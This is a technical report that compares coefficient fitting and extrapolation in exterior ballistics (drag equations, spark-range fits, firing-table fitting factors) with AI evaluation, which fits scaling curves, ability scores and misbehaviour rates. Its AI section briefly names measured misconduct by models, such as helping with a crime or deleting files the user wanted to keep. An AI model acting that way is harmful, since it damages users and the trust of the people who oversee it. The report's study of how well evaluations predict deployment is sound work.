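# Fitting coefficients to tests and predicting untested conditions, in ballistics and in AI evaluation

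## Drag, yaw, coefficients and AI test scores: the basic terms

Exterior ballistics is the study of how projectiles move through the air after they leave the gun. Ballisticians cannot test a shell at every speed, elevation, temperature and altitude at which an army might fire it. Instead, they fire a limited number of instrumented shots, adjust the numbers in a mathematical model until it reproduces those shots, and then use the model to predict how shells will fly in conditions they have not tested. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the outside groups that evaluate their systems, face a similar problem. Before release, they can test a system on thousands of questions, and they have to judge from the results how it will respond to user requests they have not yet seen.

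Tests are few because they are slow and expensive. *Complementary Roles of Spark Range and Onboard Free-Flight Measurements for Projectile Development* (Davis, Guidos and Harkins, 2009) describes testing at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, where a crew can expect to fire one to three rounds a day early in a programme. A typical test in an indoor range that photographs the projectile in flight needs four to six technicians and one or two engineers. If the projectile carries its own sensors and radio transmitter, the test typically needs a dozen technicians or more. Two campaigns in the photographic range, a decade apart, had yielded 51 shots for one type of 155 mm artillery shell.

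Theory alone cannot replace the firings. Gerhard (1960) explained in *Equations of Motion for Missiles with Six Degrees of Freedom* that nobody had found exact physical laws for the forces of the air on a missile, so ballisticians had to use empirical formulas, whose constants come from data. Gerhard added that calculations using these formulas already predicted missile motion very well for practical purposes.

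### The drag equation and the yaw law

Drag is the force with which the air resists a projectile's motion. Ballisticians calculate it from the drag equation:

D = ½ρV²S·C_D

D is the drag in newtons, ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the density of the air in kilograms per cubic metre, and V is the projectile's speed relative to the air in metres per second. S is the frontal area in square metres, which for a round projectile of diameter d is πd²/4. C_D is the drag coefficient, a number without units. A coefficient is a number in a model that sets the strength of an effect and has to be found from data. The drag coefficient represents the combined effect of the projectile's nose, base and surface on the flow of air.

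A hypothetical projectile with a mass of 10 kg, a diameter of 0.1 m and a drag coefficient of 0.30 is flying at 500 m/s through sea-level air with a density of 1.225 kg/m³. Its frontal area is 0.00785 m². Half the air density times the square of the speed is about 153,000 pascals, and multiplying that by the area and the drag coefficient gives a drag of about 361 N. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of 36 m/s², so in the next tenth of a second the projectile covers about 50 m and loses about 3.6 m/s. The drag is slightly smaller at the new speed. A trajectory program recalculates it and repeats the step, with gravity and wind included, until the projectile reaches the ground, so an error in the drag coefficient affects every step.

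All of this assumed that the projectile flies exactly nose-first, which real ones do not quite do. Yaw is the angle between a projectile's axis and its direction of motion through the air. Some of it comes from the disturbance of launch. A spinning shell also settles into a small, slowly changing yaw, the yaw of repose, as gravity bends its path. A tilted projectile shows the air more of its side, and the drag goes up. McCoy (1988), in *The Aerodynamic Characteristics of 7.62mm Match Bullets*, described the increase in three rifle bullets with this law:

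C_D = C_D0 + C_D2·δ²

C_D0 is the drag coefficient at zero yaw, C_D2 sets how strongly yaw adds to the drag, and δ is the sine of the yaw angle. The sine is squared because equal tilts to the left and right must add the same drag.

If the invented projectile has a C_D2 of 5 and a yaw of 5 degrees, then δ² is 0.0076, the extra term is 0.038, and C_D rises from 0.30 to 0.338. This increases drag by about 13%, from 361 N to 406 N. A yaw of 1 degree would add only half a percent, and a yaw of 10 degrees about 50%.

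A single drag measurement cannot separate the two coefficients. Suppose a ballistician measures a drag of 406 N without knowing the yaw. The projectile could have C_D0 = 0.30 and have flown at 5 degrees of yaw, or it could have C_D0 = 0.338 and have flown straight. Both explanations fit the measurement equally well, but they lead to different predictions for the next shot. Firing at several yaw angles separates the coefficients, provided that somebody measures the yaw, which the photographs in an indoor range make possible.

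### Why the drag coefficient is a curve

Mach number is speed divided by the speed of sound, which is about 340 m/s in sea-level air at 15 °C. The invented projectile at 500 m/s is at Mach 1.47. Below Mach 1, pressure disturbances travel ahead of a projectile, so the air starts to part before it arrives. Above Mach 1, the disturbances cannot get ahead, and the air piles up into shock waves that take energy from the projectile's motion. The V² in the drag equation does not account for this effect, so the drag coefficient has to vary with Mach number.

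The drag coefficient varies greatly with Mach number. For the M118, a military target bullet, McCoy measured coefficients of 0.15 at Mach 0.8, 0.43 at Mach 1.1, 0.39 at Mach 1.4 and 0.33 at Mach 2.2, with yaw below 4 degrees in each shot. *Experimental Tests of the Proportionality of Aerodynamic Drag to Air Density* (2015), which derived drag from a projectile's speed at a near and a far point of its flight, also found that the coefficient fell as the Mach number rose from about 1.2 to 2.9.

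A shell's C_D0 and C_D2 therefore both vary with Mach number, and the 0.30 in the worked case is the value at Mach 1.47. When ballisticians refer to "the coefficient", they mean a curve through a limited number of measured points. Where the points are sparse, someone has to decide how the curve runs between or beyond them. McCoy drew these stretches as dashed lines to indicate a trend where there were no data.

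### Fitting a model, checking it, and going beyond the tests

Calibration means adjusting a model's coefficients until its output matches measurements. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it almost the same way and also calls it "tuning". In artillery, ballisticians also use fitting factors, which are multipliers they adjust until predicted impact points match observed ones, whatever the cause of the mismatch. Validation means checking the calibrated model against measurements that were not used to adjust it. NASA defines empirical validation in terms of the model's intended uses, so a model can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

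Four of McCoy's shots illustrate the difference between calibration and validation. All four were rounds of the same 168-grain match bullet, flying at about Mach 2.2 with yaws of 1.04, 1.63, 6.24 and 6.95 degrees. The published figures allow two shots to be used for calibration and two for validation, although McCoy did not divide them this way. The shots at 1.04 and 6.24 degrees had drag coefficients of 0.337 and 0.400, which are enough to solve for the yaw law's two unknowns, giving a C_D0 of 0.335 and a C_D2 of 5.4. The other two shots test the fitted law. At 1.63 degrees it predicts 0.340, which matches McCoy's measurement. At 6.95 degrees it predicts 0.415 against a measured 0.410, which is 1.2% too high. An error of that size is not surprising, because McCoy's match bullets varied from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 0.8%.

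The same two constants predict drag poorly at another speed. For a shot at Mach 0.82 with a yaw of 4.2 degrees, they give a drag coefficient of 0.364, but McCoy measured 0.171. The law as used here does not include Mach number, so no single pair of constants can fit both speeds, and more shots at Mach 2.2 would not have helped. This is an example of model discrepancy, the error that remains in a model even when its coefficients have their true values.

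The tested range is the set of conditions covered by the data used for calibration and validation. Suppose ballisticians have fired the invented projectile at sea level, at 450, 500 and 600 m/s and with yaws of up to 5 degrees. Predicting its drag at 550 m/s is interpolation, a prediction inside the tested range. Predicting it at 300 or 750 m/s is extrapolation, a prediction outside that range. The risk of extrapolating depends on how the drag coefficient changes between the tested and predicted conditions, as well as on how far apart they are. Both 300 and 750 m/s are 150 m/s from the nearest test, but the prediction at 300 m/s is riskier because the projectile is then at Mach 0.88, on the other side of the speed of sound from the tests. At 750 m/s it is at Mach 2.2, in a region where the M118's coefficient changed slowly.

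Engineers nonetheless extrapolate routinely. NASA's standard allows it within the limits where a model still functions correctly. Davis and colleagues report a modest example with the 155 mm shell. Onboard sensors gave coefficients for Mach 0.6 to 0.82, the analysts extended them to Mach 0.9, and the results generally agreed well with those from the photographic range.

Transfer, the wider term, means using a relation fitted under one set of conditions to predict results under another, which may differ in something the tests never varied. All the shots at the invented projectile were at sea level. At an altitude of 3,000 m, air density is about 0.91 kg/m³, and using that value in the drag equation lowers the drag at 500 m/s from 361 N to about 268 N. This is valid only if C_D itself does not depend on air density. *Experimental Tests of the Proportionality of Aerodynamic Drag to Air Density*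 examined this assumption, with uncertainties below 2% in its mean drag coefficients. Density could affect the coefficient through the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity. A strong Reynolds-number effect on the drag at a projectile's base would have shown in the data, and the expected effect through skin friction was under 1%. This transfer therefore has experimental support, but using the same coefficients for a shell with a differently shaped base would not.

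Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a prediction is an interpolation. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) describes a hypothetical experiment in which people drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 m. They use the drop times to calibrate the strength of gravity and a drag coefficient, then predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 m. The height is an extrapolation, but the softball is harder to classify. Its size and density lie between those of the tested balls, which makes it look like an interpolation, but its surface differs from theirs, and the model has no term for surface. A cautious user would trust the model only for the three balls tested, between 10 and 60 m, while a bolder one would accept any ball of intermediate size and density. The National Research Council calls it an unsolved research question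 how much extra uncertainty such a prediction should carry.

### Scores, rates and other numbers fitted to AI tests

The AI models in this report are mostly large language models. These programs, trained on enormous amounts of text, answer written requests (prompts) and increasingly carry out tasks with software tools. A test suite is a fixed collection of tasks or prompts on which evaluators score a model, usually by the share of tasks it gets right. Evaluators also count failures of conduct, such as helping with a crime or deleting files the user wanted to keep. The misbehaviour rate is the share of responses or tasks with such a failure. Deployment is the use of the model by real users, with real tools and data, after release or inside a company.

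A score on its own describes the tests. To predict anything else, evaluators fit some quantity to the results, and three kinds are common.

A scaling exponent describes how a model's error falls as training uses more computation. The simplest form of the relation is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the error in predicting unseen text, C is the amount of computation, and a and the exponent b are constants fitted to a series of small models. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error by about 11%. Developers extrapolate the curve to forecast the error of models larger than any in the series.

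The ability score comes from the theory of school examinations. The evaluator assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and models the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−β))). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. After fitting these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, the evaluator can predict how a model will do on a task it has never tried, if the task's difficulty is known.

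The fitted quantity can also be a plain rate. If a model misbehaves on 4 of 20,000 test prompts, the rate is 0.02%, and a million similar prompts in deployment should produce about 200 cases. The main risk in this prediction is that the deployment prompts may not be similar to the test prompts. Evaluators use the term "distribution shift" for any difference in inputs or conditions between a test and deployment.

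Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, distinguish construct validity from external validity. Construct validity concerns whether a system's output measures what people take it to measure. External validity concerns whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which an institution will use the system. In one of their cases, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed well against the judgement of ophthalmologists. They accept this as evidence that the software can detect the disease, but using it to guide referrals in a particular clinic needs further validation there. They also warn that a common shortcut, splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets, can leave the same flaw in both, so that the system passes without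 the competence the test was meant to show. Such a check resembles validating a ballistic model calibrated at Mach 2.2 against a few held-back shots that were also fired at Mach 2.2.

The table sets the two practices side by side.

| | Ballistics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A shell or bullet | An AI model |
| Model | The drag equation and yaw law, inside a trajectory calculation | A scaling curve, a formula for ability and difficulty, or the assumption of a constant rate |
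| Coefficient | C_D0 and C_D2 at each Mach number | A scaling exponent, an ability score or a misbehaviour rate |
| Test | An instrumented firing | A run through a test suite |
| Untested condition | Another speed, yaw or air density | A larger model, a new kind of task, or real users with real tools |
| Error observed afterwards | The distance between predicted and actual impact | The gap between the predicted and actual score, or between the predicted and actual rate in deployment |

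None of the works named above draws this comparison, and filling in the same six rows for both fields does not prove that they are alike. The table raises the question of what allows a number fitted to tests to predict an untested firing well, when it does, and whether AI tests have it too.

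## Measuring drag and yaw coefficients in an instrumented range

Ballisticians get their most detailed record of a projectile's flight in a spark range, the indoor photographic range mentioned earlier, where electric sparks cast its shadow onto film at a series of stations. An analyst reads the projectile's position and tilt from the films, then looks for the coefficients that reproduce that motion. Some coefficients are accurate to a few percent, but others can be badly wrong even when the calculated flight matches the films. The projectile's flight in untested conditions may depend on the inaccurate ones.

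### From films to positions and angles

Davis and colleagues describe the U.S. Army's two spark ranges, both at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The smaller is about 100 m long, has 39 stations and takes anything from a 5.56 mm rifle bullet to a 40 mm grenade. The larger is about 220 m long, has 25 stations and takes mortar and artillery shells, most of which the crew fires into the building from a gun outside.

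At each station, an infrared sensor detects the passing projectile and triggers the spark after a preset delay. Each station takes two pictures at right angles, because a side view shows only whether the nose points up or down, and a view from above or below shows only whether it points left or right. A computer records the time of each spark. The films also show reference marks at surveyed positions, so a technician can work out the projectile's coordinates from where its shadow falls among them. Reading one film takes about a minute, and a whole shot takes 30 to 90 minutes.

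The measurements form a short table that gives a time, three coordinates and two angles for each station. Whyte, Jeung and Bradley (1973), in *Chapman-Kirk Reduction of Free-Flight Range Data to Obtain Nonlinear Aerodynamic Coefficients*, analysed twelve shots from the larger range. They put the error at no more than 3 mm in position, no more than a microsecond in time, and usually less than 0.002 radians (about 0.1 degrees) in the angles.

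The measurements have to be this precise because drag reduces speed so little over such a short distance. According to *Methods for Accurate Free Flight Measurement of Drag Coefficients* (2015), an uncertainty of 1% in the drag coefficient requires an uncertainty of 0.1% in velocity. For the invented 10 kg projectile with a drag coefficient of 0.30, an error of 0.1% in one of the two speeds would cause a larger drag error, about 3.5%, because the projectile would lose just under 3% of its speed over 200 m.

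### Fitting the equations of motion

Given the coefficients and the projectile's state at the first station, the equations of motion yield its position and tilt at all the others. The analyst has the opposite problem, since the positions and tilts are what the films provide. The Chapman-Kirk method, which Chapman and Kirk presented in 1969, solves it by repeated correction:

1. Guess the coefficients and the starting conditions, such as the speed at the first station.
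2. Calculate the flight, and from it the reading expected at each station.
3. Subtract the expected readings from the actual ones.
4. Calculate the sensitivities. A sensitivity is the amount by which an expected reading would change if one of the unknowns changed slightly.
5. Use the sensitivities to find the corrections that make the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. Apply them and go back to step 2, until the corrections become negligible.

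Suppose the invented projectile passes the first station at exactly 500 m/s and reaches another station, 200 m further on, after 405.83 ms. If the analyst guesses a drag coefficient of 0.25, the equations give an arrival time of 404.85 ms, which is 0.98 ms too early. At this guess, each increase of 0.01 in the coefficient delays the predicted arrival by 0.1955 ms, so the analyst raises the coefficient by about 0.050, to 0.300. The delay is not quite proportional to the coefficient, so a small error remains, which a second pass would remove.

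A real fit has many readings and many unknowns, and it finds all the corrections together. For each unknown n there is one equation:

Σ_k (Σ_m P_mn·P_mk)·Δa_k = Σ_m P_mn·(z_m − y_m)

Here z_m is the m-th reading, y_m is its calculated value, P_mn is the sensitivity of y_m to the n-th unknown, and Δa_k is the correction to the k-th unknown. With one reading and one unknown, this reduces to Δa = (z − y)/P, the division in the example. Ballisticians call this procedure differential correction. The equations of motion have no exact solution that would give the sensitivities, so Chapman and Kirk differentiated the equations themselves with respect to each unknown. A computer solves the resulting equations step by step, alongside the original ones.

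The analyst has to treat the starting speed as an unknown. If the analyst assumed 500 m/s and the true speed differed by 0.1%, the arrival time would shift by 0.4 ms, and the fit would produce a drag coefficient that was wrong by 0.02, or 7%. Readings at several stations can separate the two errors, because an error in speed shifts the arrival times in proportion to distance, while an error in drag shifts them roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. In general, readings can separate two unknowns only if each unknown affects the readings in a different pattern.

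### Separating C_D0 from C_D2

Yaw changes continually during flight. The yaw law adds drag in proportion to δ², so an analyst who wants one figure for a shot uses the mean squared yaw. For small angles, the sine of the yaw nearly equals the angle in radians, so mean squared yaw has the unit rad².

Suppose a crew fires two groups of shots at the same Mach number. The first group has a mean squared yaw of 0.001 rad², equivalent to a steady yaw of 1.8 degrees, and a drag coefficient of 0.305. The second has a mean squared yaw of 0.010 rad², equivalent to 5.7 degrees, and a drag coefficient of 0.350. The yaw law is a straight line when drag is plotted against squared yaw, and C_D2 is its slope:

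C_D2 = (0.350 − 0.305) / (0.010 − 0.001) = 5

C_D0 = 0.305 − 5 × 0.001 = 0.300

If each of the two measured drag coefficients could be off by 0.002, C_D2 would lie somewhere between 4.6 and 5.4.

If all the shots had flown nearly straight, with mean squared yaws of 0.0005 and 0.001 rad², the true coefficients would give drag coefficients of 0.3025 and 0.305, only 0.0025 apart. With the same possible error of 0.002 in each, C_D2 could be anything from −3 to 13. C_D0 would still lie between 0.294 and 0.306, but a prediction for a yaw of 5.7 degrees could be anywhere from 0.276 to 0.424, when the true value is 0.350. Because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of shots, it would take more than 300 times as many shots at these small yaws to determine C_D2 as well as the first two groups did.

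Whyte and colleagues had this problem with real shells. They had only two shots of one type, the 90 mm M71, at similar yaws, so they expected the slope of the line to be poorly determined. They placed some confidence in the line for only one of their four types, a mortar shell for which they had five shots at three levels of yaw. The Chapman-Kirk method partly solves this problem, because it uses the yaw at each point of the flight and can estimate both coefficients from a single shot. When they applied it to each shot separately, shots of the same type gave roughly the same C_D0 and C_D2. They called this agreement encouraging and said it was necessary for trusting the results, but perhaps not sufficient.

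Crews produce large yaws by deliberately disturbing the projectile, for instance with an asymmetric muzzle brake. Where the yaw stays small, the analyst has to take the yaw-drag coefficient, C_D2, from another source. In *Aerodynamic Coefficients of the M483A1 Determined from Spark Range Tests*, a study of a 155 mm artillery shell, Whyte (1991) held C_D2 at an estimate from earlier work when the average yaw in a group of shots was under 5 degrees, and fitted the other coefficients. A table of fitted coefficients may therefore include values that were not derived from the shots being analyzed.

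### Fitting several shots at once

A joint fit finds one set of coefficients for several shots. Each extra shot adds readings, and its starting conditions are the only new unknowns. If a model has ten coefficients and each shot has twelve starting conditions, five separate fits must find 110 numbers, while a joint fit finds 70 from the same films. A joint fit can also combine shots with small and large yaws, as the drag example requires. Whyte grouped M483A1 shots with similar Mach numbers, usually including the smallest and largest yaws available, and fitted up to five shots at a time.

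The benefit was greatest for the pitch damping coefficient, which sets how fast a shell's swings die away. Below Mach 1, an older method that assumes simple, proportional forces had given values from +47 to −30, which left it unclear whether the damping makes the swings shrink or grow. The joint fits gave values from −4 to −17. Much of the earlier scatter came from a different term, the Magnus moment, which is the turning effect of the air on a shell that is both spinning and tilted. On the M483A1 this moment changes sign at a yaw of about 4 degrees, and the usual formulas could not represent that change. Whyte replaced them with a table of values for each yaw and Mach number. The error in the form of the Magnus term had produced false values for the damping coefficient, which illustrates how the effects of model discrepancy can be hidden.

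Some of Whyte's groups mixed shells from the 1970s with shells from the late 1980s. One set of coefficients fitted both, and Whyte concluded that there was essentially no aerodynamic difference between them. This is a small piece of evidence that ballistic coefficients are reusable because the factory keeps making the same shell, in this case for a decade.

### Good fits with uncertain coefficients

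A simulation lets the analyst check a fit against forces that no range can measure. Burchett (2021), in *A First Look at Using System Identification Programs for AirCraft (SIDPAC)*, simulated two flights of a finned projectile and extracted the readings that a range with 25 stations would have recorded. Burchett estimated the coefficients directly from the simulated forces, from the densely recorded motion, and from the 25 stations, first with the starting conditions known and then with them unknown.

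For the faster flight, at 535 m/s, the four estimates of the drag coefficient at zero yaw ranged from 0.439 to 0.444. The four estimates of pitch damping were about +17, −52, −37 and −122. The last came from the fit with unknown starting conditions, which most resembles real range work. When Burchett plotted that fit's calculated flight together with the readings, the two were indistinguishable. The simulated readings had no measurement noise, so real films would probably leave the damping even less certain.

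Whyte and colleagues had described the same pattern with real shots. Coefficients that depend mainly on how often the projectile swings were easier to find than those that depend on how the swings die away. Terms in higher powers of the yaw were less reliable, and beyond some point adding another term made the calculation fail to converge or converge on wrong answers. For two shots with a strongly varying Magnus moment, they could determine no more than three terms. They advised reducing the number of unknowns, for example by fixing the zero-yaw coefficients from shots with yaws below about 3 degrees before analysing the large-yaw shots.

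*Picard Iteration for Parameter Estimation in Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Aircraft* (2026) makes a similar choice. It takes an existing aerodynamic model of the F/A-18 fighter and treats only three drag coefficients and five roll coefficients as unknown. Fixing the rest makes the calculation easier, but any error in the fixed values passes into the fitted ones.

### Limits of a short flight

A shell travelling at 300 m/s crosses the larger range in about 0.7 seconds, and some instabilities take longer than that to develop. From the fitted coefficients, Whyte calculated that at Mach 0.87 the M483A1 would end up coning steadily at a yaw of about 3.5 degrees, and that it would be slightly unstable between about 5 and 9 degrees. These predictions concern the flight beyond the range, and Whyte recommended simulating whole trajectories to find out how much the predicted motion would affect precision.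 Davis and colleagues recommend long flights with onboard sensors for such borderline cases. An earlier version of the shell had become unstable at fairly small yaws below Mach 1 and had fallen short of its intended range.

The range also tests only one ratio of spin to speed. The grooves in a gun barrel turn the shell once for every fixed distance it advances, which for the M483A1 is 20 shell diameters, or about 3.1 m. During a long flight, a shell usually loses speed faster than it loses spin. If it kept 90% of its spin while its speed fell by half, it would turn once every 11 diameters, which never happens in the range. Well-established formulas convert results from one ratio to another, but Davis and colleagues warn that some effects may be too subtle to detect except at a particular ratio. The ratio can affect whether a shell is stable. In the M71 shots, the shell left the gun slightly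 unstable and then became stable as it flew, partly because its speed was falling faster than its spin.

### Doppler radar and onboard sensors

Doppler radar follows the projectile over a much longer path. It measures radial velocity, the speed at which the projectile moves away from the radar. *Algorithms for analysis of ballistic radar data* (Grandum, 2021) describes how the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment converts these measurements into a drag curve. A program smooths the readings, corrects for the distance between the radar and the gun, and calculates the true speed along the trajectory, allowing for gravity and wind. The projectile's deceleration then gives the drag coefficient at each Mach number.

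Choosing how much to smooth takes judgement, because averaging over many readings removes noise but also blurs the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. In one of Grandum's examples, the program uses 100 readings on each side of a point at Mach 0.5 and only 5 at Mach 0.95. As a check, the program simulates the measured shot with the new drag curve and compares the calculated radial velocity with the radar's. This can reveal a mistake in the processing, but it doesn't validate the curve, because the curve came from the same shot.

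Radar gives the total drag, so dividing that drag between C_D0 and C_D2 requires a separate measurement of yaw. Radar can sometimes also measure spin, if a slot in the projectile's base makes the strength of the echo vary as the projectile turns.

Onboard sensors supply the missing angles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory builds them into a housing shaped like a standard artillery fuze, which replaces the ordinary one. The housing contains accelerometers, rotation sensors, magnetic sensors that detect the Earth's field, and optical sensors that detect the direction of the sun. A transmitter sends the readings to the ground, a technique called telemetry. The laboratory's program then combines the readings with radar and weather data and fits the equations of motion by differential correction. It starts with a simple model and adds effects in stages.

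Each reading is less accurate than one from film, but there are far more of them, and one long flight passes through many speeds. Davis and colleagues estimate that a full set of coefficients can take three to five times as many shots in a spark range. *Aerodynamic Characterizations of Asymmetric and Maneuvering 105-, 120-, and 155-mm Fin-Stabilized Projectiles* (Fresconi and Harkins, 2011) applies the method to six flights of guided projectiles with small steering fins on the nose. *Identification of the Aerodynamic Coefficients of a 155mm Artillery Shell* (Dobre, Albisser and colleagues) uses less equipment (a magnetic sensor and a tracking radar) to produce a table of coefficients by Mach number.

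The onboard method's main weakness is in measuring lift, the force that pushes a tilted shell sideways. Lift makes the shell's path curl slightly around its average line, and the curl is too small for radar, satellite positioning or the onboard accelerometers to measure directly. It is hard to measure even in the spark range. Whyte calculated that after a typical launch the M483A1's path would curl with a radius of 15 mm, about five times the error in position. The resulting error in the coefficient for the force at right angles to the shell's axis was about 7%, and it approached 15% for most supersonic shots. The shock of firing can also degrade onboard readings for up to half a second after launch, when the launch has just set the shell yawing.

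### Comparing the two methods on the M483A1

In 2003 the Army Research Laboratory and the company Arrow Tech tested the onboard method on the M483A1, which they chose because its aerodynamics were already well known. They compared telemetry and range results for the drag at zero yaw and three coefficients for turning effects, including pitch damping and the Magnus moment. The range data came from 51 shots at Mach 0.65 to 2.3, which analysts had combined into 14 groups by Mach number. (Whyte's earlier analysis counts 65 shots.) The telemetry came from firings with small propelling charges and covered only Mach 0.6 to 0.82. The extrapolation to Mach 0.9 described earlier is based on this comparison.

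Davis and colleagues describe the agreement as "generally favorable" and refer to a separate report for the accuracy of the estimates. The agreement is useful evidence because the two methods used different instruments over very different lengths of flight, and the range coefficients did not depend on the new firings. But both analyses fitted the same kind of equations by the same kind of correction, so an effect missing from the equations could have distorted both in the same way. The 51 range shots reached Mach 2.3, but the telemetry included no measurements above Mach 0.82, so the comparison does not test the range results near and above the speed of sound.

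It was also lucky that the extension stopped at Mach 0.9. In Whyte's range results, the coefficient for the moment that tips the shell's nose away from its direction of flight peaks at 4.85 near Mach 0.90, drops to 4.45 by Mach 0.96, and is back up to 4.63 near Mach 1. An analyst who had extended the telemetry curve a little further would have had no warning of the drop.

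## Fitting factors: numbers adjusted until the model matches the impact points

Each coefficient obtained from a spark range describes one effect of the air on one kind of shell. A gun crew uses something simpler, a firing table, which lists the elevation needed to reach each range with a given gun, shell and propelling charge. The crew only needs the table to land the shell in the right place, so the ballisticians who compute it add fitting factors to their trajectory model.

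A fitting factor depends on the trajectory model used to fit it, because it compensates for that model's errors. Two laboratories that fit different models to the same firings should therefore get different factors, whereas two that measure the zero-yaw drag of the same shell should agree within their measurement errors. A fitting factor also compensates for anything else that shifted the impact points that day, such as a wind that the weather balloon missed.

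### Scaling a borrowed drag curve

Measuring a whole drag curve takes many rounds, and for a long time ballisticians avoided it by borrowing one. They measured the drag of a standard projectile at many speeds, then assumed that a new projectile's curve had the same shape but stood higher or lower by a constant ratio. This ratio is the form factor, i. A chapter of a U.S. Navy textbook, *Exterior Ballistics*, in *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, combines it with the projectile's weight w and diameter d to give the ballistic coefficient:

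C = w / (i·d²)

At the same speed and in the same air, a projectile with twice the ballistic coefficient slows down half as fast.

If the M118 bullet from McCoy's tests is the standard, a bullet with a form factor of 0.8 relative to it would have drag coefficients of 0.12 at Mach 0.8 and 0.26 at Mach 2.2. If the real bullet had 0.14 at the lower speed and 0.26 at the higher one, no value of i could reproduce both. Fitting i to measured ranges would give a compromise that depended on how long the test shots had spent at each speed. Ballisticians therefore built up a collection of standard curves for different shapes. Khalil (2021), in *Study on modeling and production inaccuracies for artillery firing*, lists several and observes that a closer match in shape gives more accurate drag and uses less ammunition.

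To find i, the Navy fired four to seven shots at each of several elevations, such as 5, 15, 20, 30 and 45 degrees, and then at 15 degrees again. Analysts corrected the ranges for weather and other disturbances and worked out a separate i for each elevation. A projectile has the same shape at every elevation, so if i changes with elevation, it must include something besides shape. According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, it includes everything that affects the projectile's deceleration except weight and diameter.

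A single multiplier cannot correct several errors at once. An exercise in an old Encyclopaedia Britannica multiplies the standard drag by 0.96 for a 6-inch naval gun firing a 100 lb shot. At 2,000 yards, the calculation gives a remaining speed of 1,610 feet per second and a flight time of 3.23 seconds. The gun's range table gives 1,591 feet per second and 3.41 seconds, so the calculated speed is about 1% too high and the time about 5% too short. A slightly larger multiplier would correct the speed, but it would lengthen the flight by only about 0.02 seconds, leaving the time still about 5% too short.

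### A firing table in 1967

*The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery* (Dickinson, 1967) describes the whole process at the U.S. Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. By then most tables used a drag curve measured for the particular shell, usually in a spark range. Dickinson's ballistic coefficient is therefore weight divided by diameter squared, with no form factor. Weight and diameter can be measured directly, so in principle the coefficient needs no fitting.

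It needed fitting because the trajectory model was so simple. The laboratory had programmed the full equations of motion, which follow the shell's tilting and spinning as well as its path, but the computer took about 4 seconds to calculate each second of flight. One howitzer table required some 200,000 trajectories, averaging 50 seconds each, which would have taken about 10,000 hours. The laboratory used equations that treat the shell as a point with no yaw and no spin, and these took about 20 hours. In them, the deceleration from drag is

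ρ·V²·K_D / C

where K_D is the drag coefficient in an older notation, proportional to C_D. It varied with Mach number but not with yaw.

The firing programme for the 105 mm howitzer called for 120 rounds with each of seven charges, or 840 in all. Crews fired in groups of ten, at elevations of 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 degrees and at 3 degrees below the maximum trail angle, the steepest elevation from which the shell still comes down nose first. Some groups used hot or cold propellant, or shells slightly heavier or lighter than standard, which let the analysts calculate corrections for those conditions.

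For each group, the computer then searched for the value of C that would reproduce the average observed range:

1. Start with C equal to weight over diameter squared, and calculate the range using the measured weather and muzzle velocity.
2. If the calculated range is too short, raise C by one sixteenth. If it is too long, lower C by one sixteenth. Calculate the range again.
3. Estimate a better C from the last two attempts, by interpolating or extrapolating, and repeat until the calculated range agrees with the observed one.

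For the invented 10 kg projectile, C starts at 10/0.1², or 1,000 kg/m². Suppose the model gives a range of 9,800 m, but the crew observed 10,000 m. Raising C to 1,062.5 might give 10,050 m. Interpolating between the two attempts suggests a C of 1,050, which another trajectory or two would be enough to refine. The final C is 5% above the value calculated from the measured mass and diameter. The calculation doesn't identify the cause of that difference. The drag curve could be too high, the measured muzzle velocity could be too low, or the equations could be missing something.

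The analysts next fitted a single constant C to the combined groups at 45 degrees and below, together with the jump, a small difference between the gun's elevation and the angle at which the shell leaves, caused by the shock of firing. One set of ranges can separate the two because they affect range differently. A small change of angle changes the range a lot at 5 degrees and hardly at all near 45, where the range is close to its maximum. Jump varies between guns and between occasions, so the analysts removed it, and the published table gave the true angle of departure.

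Above 45 degrees a constant C no longer worked. A shell fired steeply develops a large yaw near the top of its path, and yaw adds drag, but K_D in this model stayed at its zero-yaw value. The only way to get more drag out of the equations was to reduce C. If yaw raised the average drag by 10%, for instance, C would have to fall by 9%. Dickinson fitted C above 45 degrees as a quadratic function of the angle of departure φ, and required the curve to join the constant smoothly. Those conditions leave only one number, a, to be found from the high-angle firings:

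C(φ) = C₄₅ + a·(φ − 45°)²

C₄₅ is the constant from the lower elevations. C was originally weight over diameter squared, but it now varied with the gun's elevation. Dickinson explained that C decreases to keep the ratio K_D/C correct.

### Matching the end of the path but not the middle

According to Dickinson, trajectories from this model matched real ones at the end points but not exactly in between. Even when the calculated range was right, the calculated flight time was too short, which Dickinson attributed to "the fallibility of the mathematical model". This error matters when the shell carries a time fuze, which bursts it a set number of seconds after firing. For a shell moving at 300 m/s, an error of half a second shifts the burst by 150 m.

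The analysts had already set C to match the range, so they could not also use it to correct the calculated time. Instead, they subtracted the calculated time from the observed time and fitted a curve to the difference. They tried several formulas, including straight lines that turn into quadratics and a cubic that starts from zero partway through the table, and kept the best. The model also left out drift, the sideways movement caused by spin. To estimate it, they subtracted the calculated effects of wind and the Earth's rotation from the observed deflection and fitted a formula to what remained. The chosen formula had to have a small error and give "a physically logical curve".

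A modern comparison by Khalil shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Khalil simulated a 155 mm M107 shell with a better model and no fitting, leaving the drag and lift factors at 1. Against one real shot, tracked by radar, the results were:

| | Real shot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to highest point | 4,672 m | 4,648 m |
| Height of highest point | 921 m | 925 m |
| Distance to impact | 8,611 m | 8,562 m |
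| Drift at impact | 95 m | 90 m |

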